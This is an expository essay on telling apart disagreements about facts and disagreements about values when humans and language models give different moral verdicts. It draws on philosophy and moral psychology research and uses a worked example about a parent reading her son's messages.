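# Separating factual construal from value disagreement when AI and humans judge differently

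## Two ways to disagree about the same case

Two judges can disagree about whether an act is right, wrong or acceptable because they read the facts of the case differently, because they give the same facts different importance, or both. Philosophers have distinguished these sources of moral disagreement since at least the 1930s. The distinction is now of practical use because researchers routinely compare people's moral judgments with those of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

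Such comparisons usually rely on *vignettes*, short written cases used to elicit a moral judgment. The judge's final answer, such as "acceptable" or "wrong", is the *verdict*. The verdict depends partly on the judge's *construal*, or reading of the facts, including unstated ones such as what someone intended, what was at stake, how likely an outcome was, and who stood to be affected. It also depends on the judge's *value weights*, which are how much each fact counts for or against the act once the judge accepts it as a fact.

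### Dana and her son's messages

Take a vignette of one sentence: Dana reads her teenage son's private messages. A model calls this acceptable and a person calls it wrong. Nothing in the sentence explains why Dana looked, so each judge has to guess whether the son was in danger. Let p be the probability that he was, m the cost of missing a real danger, and i the cost of an intrusion that turns out to have been needless. If Dana leaves the messages alone, the expected cost is p × m. If she reads them, it is (1 − p) × i. Reading is therefore acceptable when

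p × m > (1 − p) × i

and the left side minus the right side gives a score, positive for "acceptable" and negative for "wrong". The table sets the model beside two people, Ruth and Karl, who both object to what Dana did.

| Judge | p | m | i | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | acceptable |
| Ruth | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | wrong |
| Karl | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | wrong |

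Ruth uses the same weights as the model but thinks the son was probably fine, so she disagrees with it only on construal. Karl puts the danger at 0.4, as the model does, but he considers a missed danger no worse than a needless intrusion, so his disagreement is entirely about values. Both give the verdict "wrong", and an observer who hears only that word cannot tell Ruth's disagreement from Karl's.

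Rearranging the inequality shows that reading is acceptable when p exceeds i / (m + i). This threshold is 0.2 for the model and Ruth, and 0.5 for Karl. Ruth would therefore change her verdict if she learned that the chance of danger was greater than one in five.

The arithmetic makes two simplifications that matter later. First, it treats differences in m as differences in values, which is fair only if all the judges have the same danger in mind. If one imagines a bad crowd at school and another imagines a suicide plan, their figures for m differ at least partly because they construe the stakes differently. Second, it assumes that everyone weighs costs. A person who holds that a parent must never read private messages, whatever the risk, fits the formula only if i is enormous, and "cost" is probably not the right word for that person's objection.

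### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Charles Stevenson drew a closely related distinction, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, in an essay written in 1941 that opens his collection *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to let the other's go unchallenged. Doctors disagree in this way about the causes of an illness. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so that their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Stevenson's example is two men planning dinner, one of whom wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes.

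A belief can be about attitudes. Two people who dispute whether most voters will favour a new tax disagree in belief, even though the dispute is about voters' attitudes, and they may feel the same about the tax themselves.

Moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union representative holds that a company ought to pay higher wages and the company's representative holds that it ought not. They may also disagree in belief about how much the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. Stevenson nevertheless treats the disagreement in attitude as primary, for two reasons. First, it determines which beliefs are relevant. The wage level of fifty years ago is irrelevant, even if both sides agree on it, because it is unlikely to change either side's attitude. Second, it determines when the argument ends. The union stops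 arguing if the company comes to favor the higher wage, even if the company still doubts the union's figures on living costs, but the dispute remains unsettled if the two agree on every figure and still want different wages.

This distinction fits the Dana case closely, though not exactly. The model and Ruth disagree in attitude as well as in belief, since one favours what Dana did and the other opposes it. Their disagreement in attitude is, in Stevenson's phrase, "rooted in" disagreement in belief, and such disagreements would often disappear if the parties knew the nature and consequences of what they are arguing about. Karl's disagreement is not rooted in belief. Stevenson's example of this kind is a sympathetic man and a cold one arguing about a public dole. They could learn every consequence of the dole and still disagree, because their temperaments differ. The difference in value weights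 that the Dana arithmetic isolates is thus the part of a disagreement in attitude that would remain if the parties agreed in belief.

Stevenson made the distinction part of a wider theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* places him among the developers of emotivism, the view that people use ethical terms much like exclamations and commands, to express approval or disapproval. The distinction does not depend on emotivism. A philosopher who thinks that moral claims state facts would say that Karl has a true or false belief about how much a missed danger matters, but would still have to separate this belief from Karl's estimate of the danger, because different evidence bears on each.

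Stevenson was also writing about people who want to change each other's minds. In a typical test, a model and a few hundred people answer separately and nobody tries to persuade anyone, so "disagreement" means only that their verdicts differ. His question about what would lead the parties to agree still applies.

### Disputes that are only about words

Some apparent moral disagreements come from neither different beliefs about the facts nor different values. Suppose the model answers that Dana did no harm, and a person replies that she obviously harmed her son. The model may be using "harm" only for injury and distress, while the person uses it for any setback, including a loss of privacy that the son never discovers. If so, the two may share every belief about the case and give everything the same weight.

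In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. He opens with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and a group of people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it. Distinguishing the two senses resolves the dispute.

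Chalmers offers a test he calls the method of elimination. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a disagreement they can still state without it. For Dana, that means dropping "harm" and asking more specific questions. Was the son distressed? Did he lose control over who reads what he writes? How much should that loss count if he never finds out? The parties disagree about construal if they differ over whether he was distressed, and about values if they differ over how much an undiscovered loss of privacy counts. If they find no difference, the dispute was verbal. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, gives the usual view that the right thing to do then is to declare it over. Many disputes are only partly verbal. Chalmers also points out that agreement can be verbal, when two people accept the same sentence while meaning different things by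 it.

The method stops working for words such as "right" and "ought". Chalmers imagines a Kantian, who judges acts by duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by results. They agree on all the non-moral properties of an act but disagree about whether it is right. If they can't use "right", "ought" or any related word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks the dispute is still real and not just verbal. He considers it a bedrock dispute, meaning that it is about a concept too basic to restate in simpler terms.

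A researcher testing models can therefore replace "harm" with something more specific, but has to keep the verdict word and can at most define it precisely. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, defines every number on a seven-point scale, from 1 for a clear moral violation to 7 for an act that is entirely acceptable or praiseworthy. Even so, a rater who thinks that Dana did nothing wrong, and nothing admirable either, has to decide what a 7 means.

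### How researchers test models on vignettes

Researchers write or borrow a set of short cases, give them to a model and to people with a fixed answer format, and compare the answers. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral test cases. Three human annotators labelled each item, and the majority label was the reference. People and models both had to judge the scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances and add no hypothetical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of items.

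Other studies ask for a choice between two options. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads the profiles of two patients, with their ages, drinking habits and number of dependents, and decides which of them receives the only available kidney. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the study put all 14 choices to each model 60 times and compared how often it chose each patient with how often human respondents did. For the same reason, *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) planned 20 runs of every ambiguous vignette and 10 of every explicit one on each of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

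A verdict also has to be stable before it makes sense to ask where it comes from, and in some tests it is not. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pairs of moral violations, in both orders, and asked which was worse. In 26 of 30 sets of vignettes, reversing the order was enough to change how the model ranked the values, or where its choices failed to form a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with results that held in three of its six sets. All five models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to models that reason before they answer. A person's disagreement with one of those unstable verdicts would have come from the order of the options, not from a difference in construal or values.

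Several researchers object that matching verdicts is too weak a test, even when the verdicts are stable. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, doubt that existing evaluations capture the moral reasoning that models need as advisers and autonomous agents. *Position* (2026) argues that the field has focused on whether outputs align with human values and has given little attention to whether models identify the morally relevant features of a situation. According to *Discerning What Matters* (2025), test scenarios typically highlight those features, so the judge has less to work out. The benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to checking construal directly. Its rubric covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and includes a check that the response makes no unwarranted assumptions about background conditions or other people's motives.

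There is good evidence that people and models can reach similar verdicts while construing a case differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a vignette about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people (125 and 742) and five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b) rated the physician's moral character and motives on six-point scales. Both people and models rated the physician's character higher for reporting the fraud than for staying silent, though for Llama the gap disappeared when the report went to the press. They differed on the physician's motives, and comparing character ratings alone would have missed most of that difference. In the smaller human group, reporting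 left ratings of the wish to help others essentially unchanged (−0.01 points) and raised ratings of hostile motives by 0.66. In every model, reporting raised ratings of the wish to help by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, while ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently.

Machidon and colleagues had people and models tick the moral principles that supported each answer, such as harm, promise-keeping or respect. On everyday moral cases, agreement on labels was 88 percent, but the overlap between human and model selections of principles was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. The human annotators' overlap with one another was only 0.42, so people and models differed only slightly more than people differed among themselves. The selections also don't show whether a disagreement is about facts or values. An annotator who leaves "harm" unticked may believe that nobody was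 hurt, or may think that the hurt was too slight to matter.

### Why the source matters

The two kinds of disagreement call for different remedies. Evidence about the son, or about how often teenagers in his position are in danger, should bring Ruth's and the model's estimates of p together, and because their weights are the same, their verdicts will then agree. Karl already accepts the model's estimate, so confirming it won't resolve their disagreement. If new evidence shows that the danger is near certain, p passes his threshold of 0.5 and he approves too in that case. But his weights still differ from the model's, so they will disagree again in the next case where the danger is moderate.

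Stevenson reached the same conclusion about science and ethics in general. He thought scientific methods can settle a dispute about values only to the extent that agreement in belief leads to agreement in attitude, and he saw no guarantee that it would. When it doesn't, he thought no rational method remains, although one person may still change another's attitude by persuasion.

Ordinary observers seem to hold a rough version of this view. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) had 475 people in the United States read about two managers who disagreed over a daycare centre at work or a technology for cutting emissions. The managers disagreed about whether the project would have its intended effect, whether the company had a moral duty to pursue it, or both. Compared with managers who agreed on both points, a disagreement about effects lowered the perceived chance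 of a settlement by 0.58 points on a five-point scale, a disagreement about duty by 0.87, and both together by 1.68. The difference between effects and duty is less certain than it looks here, because one earlier study by the same team found no difference and another gave mixed results. More telling evidence comes from one of those earlier studies, in which participants proposed ways to resolve the conflict. They mentioned "research" and "statistical data" only when the managers disagreed purely about effects. All of these findings concern what onlookers expect, and none come from resolving real disputes.

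A developer can do damage by mistaking one source of disagreement for the other. Suppose a company learns that people like Ruth object to the model's verdict on Dana, takes this for a difference in values, and retrains the model until its m falls from 4 to 1. The model now scores the case at −0.2, matching Ruth's verdict that Dana was wrong. In a new case, everyone, including the model, puts the danger at 0.3. Ruth scores it at 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and approves of reading the messages, as the original model would have. The retrained model scores it at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and objects. The company has replaced a disagreement that better information would have resolved with a difference in values, which better information can't resolve.

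The company's problem with Karl is different, because no study of teenagers will show whether his weights or the model's are the right ones to build in. It is technically possible to change how the model weighs values. Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a small set of human kidney decisions brought models substantially closer to the choices people make overall, but somebody first had to choose whose decisions to train on. Wasson and colleagues leave open which ordering of values a model should have, because the answer depends on where the system is deployed and for whom. They suggest that the aim in a high-stakes setting governed by protocol may be a single ordering applied consistently, while a model with many different users may need to accommodate several.

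## How far human moral disagreement is about facts

People who appear to have different values may be judging different situations. If this is usually so, most moral disagreement comes from construal, and people would largely agree about right and wrong once they agreed about what was going on. Psychologists have defended versions of this thesis since the 1930s, and a large set of studies published in 2026 applies it to American politics. A difficulty for the thesis is that people's values can affect how they read the facts.

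### Duncker, Asch and the meaning of an act

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker made the argument in a 1939 critique of ethical relativism. Relativists pointed to practices that one society condemns and another accepts, and inferred that the two societies hold different moral principles. Duncker replied that this follows only if both societies are judging the same act. The same outward behaviour can have different *situational meanings*, his term for the features of the situation that people have in mind when they act or judge.

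Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* recounts Duncker's example of lending at interest, which was the sin of usury in biblical times but which hardly anyone objects to today. Early borrowers were generally in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, borrowers typically use the money to make a profit, so it seems fair that the lender gets a share. Duncker concluded that there were "two different meanings of money-lending", each with its own valuation, and that people had not changed their valuation of usury. He expected a difference in meaning to underlie every difference in valuation.

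Solomon Asch developed the argument in his 1952 textbook *Social Psychology*. He took relativism's essential claim to be that people can evaluate the same situation in opposite ways, and he doubted that the usual examples showed this. One example was the killing of parents who were still healthy. Some societies that did this believed that people live on in the next world in the condition in which they died, so they thought a son who waited would condemn his father to permanent frailty. Asch made the same point about an experiment in which students read that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing. Students who attributed the sentence to Thomas Jefferson tended to take "rebellion" to mean political agitation, while those who attributed it to Lenin tended to take it to mean violent revolution. The two groups differed both in how much they agreed with the sentence and in what they took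 it to claim.

The argument requires a way to establish what an act means to people without relying on whether they approve of it. Historians can do this for lending by finding out what borrowers did with the money. Other evidence is weaker. Ragsdale asked people to rank a list of values and explain what each one meant to them, and found that the equality one person ranked first was very different from the equality another ranked last. This fits Duncker's view if people interpret equality first and rank it afterwards, but someone who already dislikes equality may describe it unflatteringly for that reason.

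### Informational assumptions

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel called the factual beliefs in this argument *informational assumptions*. In 1987, he, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig used the idea to reinterpret interviews that the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues had conducted in the Indian state of Orissa. Many of the Hindus they interviewed considered it a serious wrong for a widow to eat fish. Shweder saw this as evidence that cultures differ in what morality is about. Turiel and his colleagues pointed out that the interviewees thought fish would stir the widow's sexual appetite and that her behaviour would then offend her dead husband's spirit, so in their view the meal had a victim.

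Wainryb's *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991) examines the role of informational assumptions in moral judgments. For example, two parents may agree that nobody should hurt a child for no purpose, but disagree about spanking because one believes it teaches a child to behave and the other believes it only hurts. Abortion is harder to classify. Ragsdale treats it as another case of differing context, because opponents generally believe that the fetus is a fully human being and supporters generally don't. But two people can accept every finding of embryology and still disagree about whether the fetus is a fully human being, so this belief seems to contain a judgment about how much the fetus matters.

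Ordinary people use Duncker's explanation when a disagreement is strange enough. Hagop Sarkissian and his colleagues told Americans about a man who tests his new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. One judge calls this wrong and another calls it permissible. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when the dissenter came from an isolated Amazonian culture and 3.2 when the dissenter was an alien. Sarkissian took the decline as a sign that people become relativists once they consider very different judges.

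Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants imagined the alien judging a different stabbing, perhaps one where the victim had consented as part of a ritual or was being punished for a crime. The alien could then be right about the act it had in mind. The researchers repeated the design with 615 people and asked how the dissenting judge had understood the act, and the answers supported their suspicion. When they rewrote the cases to deal with such misunderstandings, participants mostly said that only one judge could be correct. These results show what onlookers assume about a disagreement, but they can't show where real disagreements come from. They also show how difficult it is to fix a construal in writing, since even the description of a random stabbing left room for a justification.

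### Who is vulnerable

*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of the thesis. Womick and colleagues argue that liberals and conservatives share a concern with harm but disagree about who is especially likely to suffer it. They call beliefs about who is especially likely to suffer harm *assumptions of vulnerability* and class them among Turiel's informational assumptions. According to Manne (2026), in *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*, the paper reports twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in total.

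An earlier preprint by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues reports a pilot and eight studies. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they thought a target was "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimization, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. They used the word "especially" because nearly everyone agrees that any human being can be hurt, so a milder question would have produced top ratings for every target. In the pilot, an orphan girl, a child with Down's syndrome and a newborn puppy averaged 4.02. A chief executive, a professional wrestler and an accountant averaged 2.12.

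In one study, 400 people rated the vulnerability of six targets and judged six scenarios. Liberals tend to condemn three of the scenarios, such as the long detention of illegal immigrants at the Mexican border, and conservatives tend to condemn the other three, such as students burning the American flag. Conservatism predicted less condemnation of the first three, with a standardised coefficient of −0.47, which shrank to −0.29 when the researchers added the vulnerability ratings to the analysis. It predicted more condemnation of the other three, and adding the ratings reduced that coefficient from 0.39 to 0.26. If the ratings measure a cause of the verdicts, they account for between a third and two-fifths of the link between ideology and verdict.

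Another study, with 932 participants, grouped the targets into four themes. The table's last column gives the share of variation in verdicts on matching scenarios that the vulnerability ratings explained, beyond what political ideology and a questionnaire on moral values already explained.

| Theme and targets | Average vulnerability (1 to 5) | Correlation with conservatism | Additional variation explained |
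|---|---|---|---|
| The environment (rainforest, coral reef, Earth) | 4.06 | −0.36 | 10% |
| The "othered" (undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people) | 3.87 | −0.47 | 5% |
| The powerful (authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders) | 2.45 | 0.29 | 2% |
| The divine (God, Jesus, the Bible) | 1.78 | 0.26 | 4% |

Liberals and conservatives mostly agree on how groups rank in vulnerability. Womick told Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, that extreme liberals and extreme conservatives both saw transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. The liberals saw a much larger gap between the two pairs. The same pattern appeared in a sample of 1,832 religious Americans, and again when 403 people rated abstract definitions of the four themes without examples.

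To test whether perceived vulnerability can change a moral verdict, the researchers had 506 people read about the head of an investment bank who is walking to her car at dusk. A homeless man asks her for money and she hurries by. Before judging her, one group wrote a few sentences about how she might be vulnerable to harm and mistreatment, a second group did the same for the homeless man, and a control group wrote nothing. Writing about the executive raised her vulnerability rating from 2.40 to 2.71 and lowered the perceived wrongness of her conduct from 4.34 to 3.85 on a seven-point scale. Writing about the homeless man barely changed the wrongness rating, which was 4.38 compared with 4.34 in the control group. Dolan reports that writing about him made her conduct seem significantly more wrong, but the preprint's figures support this only in comparison with the group that wrote about the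 executive.

This experiment is the paper's best evidence that construal drives verdicts, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. It is less clear which part of the construal changed. A woman alone near a parking garage at nightfall has a reason to hurry past a stranger, and people who had just written about the dangers she faces may have thought of that reason. If so, they would have excused her because they had a new belief about her motive, not because they had come to see executives as likely victims.

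Most of the other studies are correlational. In one, 278 people judged whether an unfamiliar Chinese character meant something vulnerable, just after a word such as "rainforest" flashed on the screen. These quick responses correlated with the same people's considered ratings, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.45. Womick and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't make up the ratings afterwards as justifications. The correlation makes deliberate invention less likely, but a person's values could also shape quick associations.

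### The reply from moral foundations theory

Womick and colleagues present their account as a rival to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues. The theory holds that moral intuitions fall into at least five groups, concerning care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Spanning our differences* summarises Haidt's view as being that moral disagreement is often about how much weight to give each of these concerns. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* gives the political version, in which liberals put more moral weight than conservatives on harm and unfairness, and conservatives put more on disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity.

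One of the twelve studies tested the two accounts against each other, using 484 people's positions on eight issues, including transgender rights and health insurance regulation. Dolan reports that vulnerability ratings explained differences that moral foundations did not, and that they were a much stronger predictor on issues involving the environment and marginalised groups. Womick and colleagues write in their abstract that vulnerability explains the link between ideology and moral judgment "usually better than moral foundations".

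They also accuse the theory of circularity. Its questionnaire measures people's foundations by asking for moral judgments, and researchers then use the answers to explain moral judgments. A defender can reply that any explanation based on values must eventually stop at values. The explanation is still informative if people's answers to general questions about loyalty predict their verdicts on cases the questionnaire never mentioned.

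Haidt and his colleague Jesse Graham had already objected to other psychologists' proposal that people adopt conservatism partly because it reduces fear and uncertainty. According to *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition*, Haidt and Graham complained that this proposal devalued principles that conservatives sincerely hold, such as loyalty to one's group and respect for superiors. A similar complaint could apply to the vulnerability account, since someone who condemns burning a Bible as disrespectful may not believe that the Bible, or God, can be hurt.

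Experiments that control who the question is about provide more direct evidence. A question about respect for authority may make both conservatives and liberals think of the police, so that their answers reflect their views of a conservative institution and not of authority as such. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, the researchers specified a politically moderate target group, and conservatives still endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than liberals did. In a second study, though, the usual pattern for care reversed when the people who needed care were conservatives. The researchers concluded that both real differences in moral concerns and group loyalties affected the answers. The real differences may be smaller than the public thinks, since participants in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* exaggerated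 them when answering as a typical member of either side.

There is also evidence that people can share a concern with harm and still weigh it differently. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes three studies, with American and British participants, that used dilemmas in which a moral norm can conflict with the best outcome. Liberals' judgments were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives' were. The two groups were equally sensitive to norms, so the studies do not support the idea that conservatives give norms more weight in general.

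Haidt's older work contains the hardest cases for a theory based on victims. In 1993 he published a study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias in which Brazilians and Americans judged offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Many participants condemned these acts, and how much an act bothered participants predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it harmed anyone. Kurt Gray, one of Womick's co-authors, has argued in reply that people intuitively see victims even in acts that researchers designed to have none. If so, participants construe these acts differently from the researchers and don't see them as harmless.

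Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, another co-author, told Manne that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". The studies don't support so broad a claim, because more than half of the association between ideology and verdicts remained after the researchers accounted for vulnerability. That remainder may include other factual beliefs, for example about whether detention deters illegal immigration, so it isn't a measure of value differences either.

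### When values shape the reading of the facts

Everything so far assumes that people first interpret the facts and then make a moral judgement. An experiment that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003 casts doubt on this order. People in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of these readers, 82 percent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read a version in which he is just as aware of the side effect and just as indifferent to it, but the programme helps the environment. Only 23 percent of them said that he helped it intentionally.

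A construal is supposed to include facts about intention, so the *Knobe effect* suggests that part of a construal can depend on moral evaluation. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, place it among several similar findings. In one, people read about a young man who had a car accident while speeding home, and they considered him a greater cause of the accident if he was rushing to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing to hide their anniversary present.

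Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what the Knobe effect means. People who want to blame the chairman may mistakenly overstate his intention. Knobe has argued that the ordinary concept of intentional action includes moral considerations, and that people who call the harm intentional are therefore using the word correctly. Others think people are making a reasonable inference about the chairman's character. Most people would avoid causing a harm they knew about, so going ahead anyway is strong evidence of his character, whereas going ahead with a plan he knows will bring a benefit is almost no evidence. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by asking narrower questions, such as whether the chairman knew about the effect and whether he cared about it. The story states the answers to both, and they are the same in the harm and benefit versions.

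Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested more widely whether values influence factual beliefs. They asked over 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education. For each, participants said how morally right or wrong it was regardless of its consequences, and then estimated its benefits and harms. The more inherently wrong people considered a policy, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. The same happened with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley would save several others. People who thought pushing him was inherently wrong also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley, and expected him to suffer more pain.

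Such correlations might only show that people judge policies by their results, regardless of their instructions. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. The essays made only moral arguments and didn't mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other cost or benefit. They changed participants' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Participants who read that capital punishment is immoral became more inclined to think that it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime, and those who read the opposite essay moved the other way.

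Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call this process *factualization*, which means constructing apparently descriptive justifications for moral evaluations. They consider it one source of the factual divide between conservative and liberal America. It may not be irrational. Tappin (2019), in *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation*, concludes that researchers can reasonably infer bias only when beliefs depart systematically from a well-specified standard. For example, a reader might infer from a persuasive moral defence of execution that its supporters are careful people who would not tolerate many mistakes. Even if that inference were sensible, a factual belief would have changed because a moral one did.

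People may not want to correct the influence of their values on their beliefs, even when they notice it. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support. For example, they thought loyalty could justify believing in a friend's innocence. Telling people to set their values aside may therefore fail because they see nothing wrong with letting those values shape their beliefs.

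Womick's correlations could reflect influence in either direction. A person who condemns abortion may do so because the fetus seems vulnerable, or may see it as vulnerable because abortion seems wrong. The experiment with the bank executive shows that perceived vulnerability can influence moral judgment, and the capital punishment essays show that moral evaluation can influence factual belief. Neither shows how much of the existing disagreement between liberals and conservatives arose in each way.

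### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Word choice can also mix facts with value judgments. Someone who calls an act cruel reports that a person caused suffering willingly or with indifference, and also condemns it. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts *thick*. Thin concepts, such as "wrong", evaluate an act but reveal little about what happened. "Snooped" is a thick word, so a judge who says that Dana snooped on her son's messages, rather than that she read them, has nearly given a verdict.

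Philosophers disagree about whether a thick concept can be divided into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. R. M. Hare thought it could, so that someone who saw nothing bad in cruelty could still pick out cruel acts by their descriptive features. John McDowell doubted this, because cruel acts may have nothing in common that a neutral description would capture. For example, dentists knowingly cause pain but are not cruel, and a joke can be cruel even if it does no physical harm. According to McDowell, someone who had no idea what people object to in cruelty might therefore be unable to tell which new cases the word covers.

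A good reply is that understanding an evaluation doesn't require sharing it. An atheist anthropologist can learn to recognise what a community will call blasphemous. She has to know what the community reveres, but Stevenson counted beliefs about other people's attitudes as factual beliefs. So even if McDowell is right that nobody can apply a thick word without reference to values, Hare is right that one can apply it without holding those values.

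Womick and colleagues treat "vulnerable" as a purely descriptive word. They say that assumptions of vulnerability are not intrinsically moral, just as there is nothing evil in the fact that children are easier to hurt than adults. This is plausible for the question about being "harmed", at least if participants take harm to mean injury or suffering. It is less plausible for the questions about "mistreatment" and "victimization", because to mistreat people is to treat them badly or unfairly, and the preprint describes people using all three terms when someone suffers from unjust treatment.

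In one scenario, a judge fires two state troopers for using excessive force on an aggressive and disrespectful teenager. Participants rate how immoral this is and how vulnerable state troopers are to mistreatment. Someone who thinks courts often punish officers unfairly will give high ratings on both questions, so the correlation between them will partly reflect one moral judgment measured twice. This is close to the circularity that Womick and colleagues see in moral foundations theory. Participants answered the three vulnerability questions consistently, but that doesn't establish that their answers were about facts.

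The ratings of sacred objects raise the same doubt. In a study of 396 people, conservatives rated the American flag and the Bible as more vulnerable than liberals did, and also as more alive. The researchers concluded that the perceived vulnerability was not simply metaphorical. But the average rating for aliveness was only 1.40 on a scale that starts at 1, against 2.38 for vulnerability, and aliveness explained only a little over a quarter of the association between conservatism and vulnerability. Many participants may have meant that other people are likely to desecrate the flag, which is partly a prediction and partly a view about how people ought to treat it.

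In *Who Counts as a Victim?*, Stewart-Williams also suggests, based on Womick's results, that liberals may tend to see victimhood as belonging to groups and conservatives as belonging to individuals. If so, some of their disagreement could be about what words mean. A liberal who rates police officers as invulnerable may be comparing the average position of groups in society, while a conservative who rates them as more vulnerable may mean that any officer can be hurt.

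Chalmers's method of elimination would help here. Instead of asking how "vulnerable" a given police officer is, a researcher could ask how likely it is that someone will assault the officer in the coming year, how badly the officer would be hurt, and how easily the officer could get redress. The researcher could also ask whether it is wrong to insult an officer. Crime statistics and medical evidence could correct the answers about assault and injury, but not the answer about insults. Asked this way, liberals and conservatives might turn out to disagree about facts either less or more than the original ratings suggest.

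### Can the two sources be separated?

A strong conclusion would be that nobody can separate construal from values, even in principle. A weaker one would be that the two influence each other but are distinct and can be studied separately. Liu and Ditto are cautious, writing that in moral reasoning "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*).

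The best argument for the strong conclusion combines the psychology with the philosophy of language. To learn how a person construes a case, a researcher has to ask in words, and many morally important words are thick. The researcher can use plainer words, but must then select a few details from everything that could be true of the case, and a sense of what matters guides that selection. The person's answers may also depend on a verdict they have already reached. According to this argument, no one ever observes a reading of the facts that values have not influenced. Asch's view that a thing's meaning depends on its whole context also suggests this, if the context includes what the judge cares about.

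The best argument for the weak conclusion is that the evidence that moral evaluations influence factual beliefs depends on distinguishing the two. Liu and Ditto changed people's moral evaluation of execution and found that their beliefs about how often it kills innocent people changed too. They could not have found this if the belief and the evaluation were the same thing. A review of old convictions could also show that the belief is false, and a person who accepted the review could still consider execution immoral. Few of Liu and Ditto's participants held such mixed views, but the views are coherent.

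Other researchers have studied both sources of disagreement together. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, studied whether children understood that another person may judge differently from them because that person has different information or gives the same information a different weight. The children heard stories about a boy who misbehaves. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, told participants whether someone had kept or broken a moral norm and how good or bad the result was. Because he had supplied both facts himself, he could estimate the weight participants gave each one, using a model in which the verdict is a weighted average of the two. For people who scored high on idealism, the weights had to vary with the case, and keeping to the norm counted for less when the result was extremely bad.

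The weak conclusion is better supported, though the argument for the strong one rules out some easy methods. Answers to a single question about "harm", "intention" or "vulnerability" aren't a neutral record of how someone construed a case, especially if that person has already given a verdict. Narrower questions reduce this problem, but they may not remove it when the disputed belief is something like whether a fetus is fully human, because no plainer description seems to capture what the two sides disagree about. The influence of values on beliefs is also different from an interaction between construal and values, where a change in construal matters more under some value weights than under others. That interaction can occur even if values don't affect what anyone believes.

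### What would survive agreement on the facts

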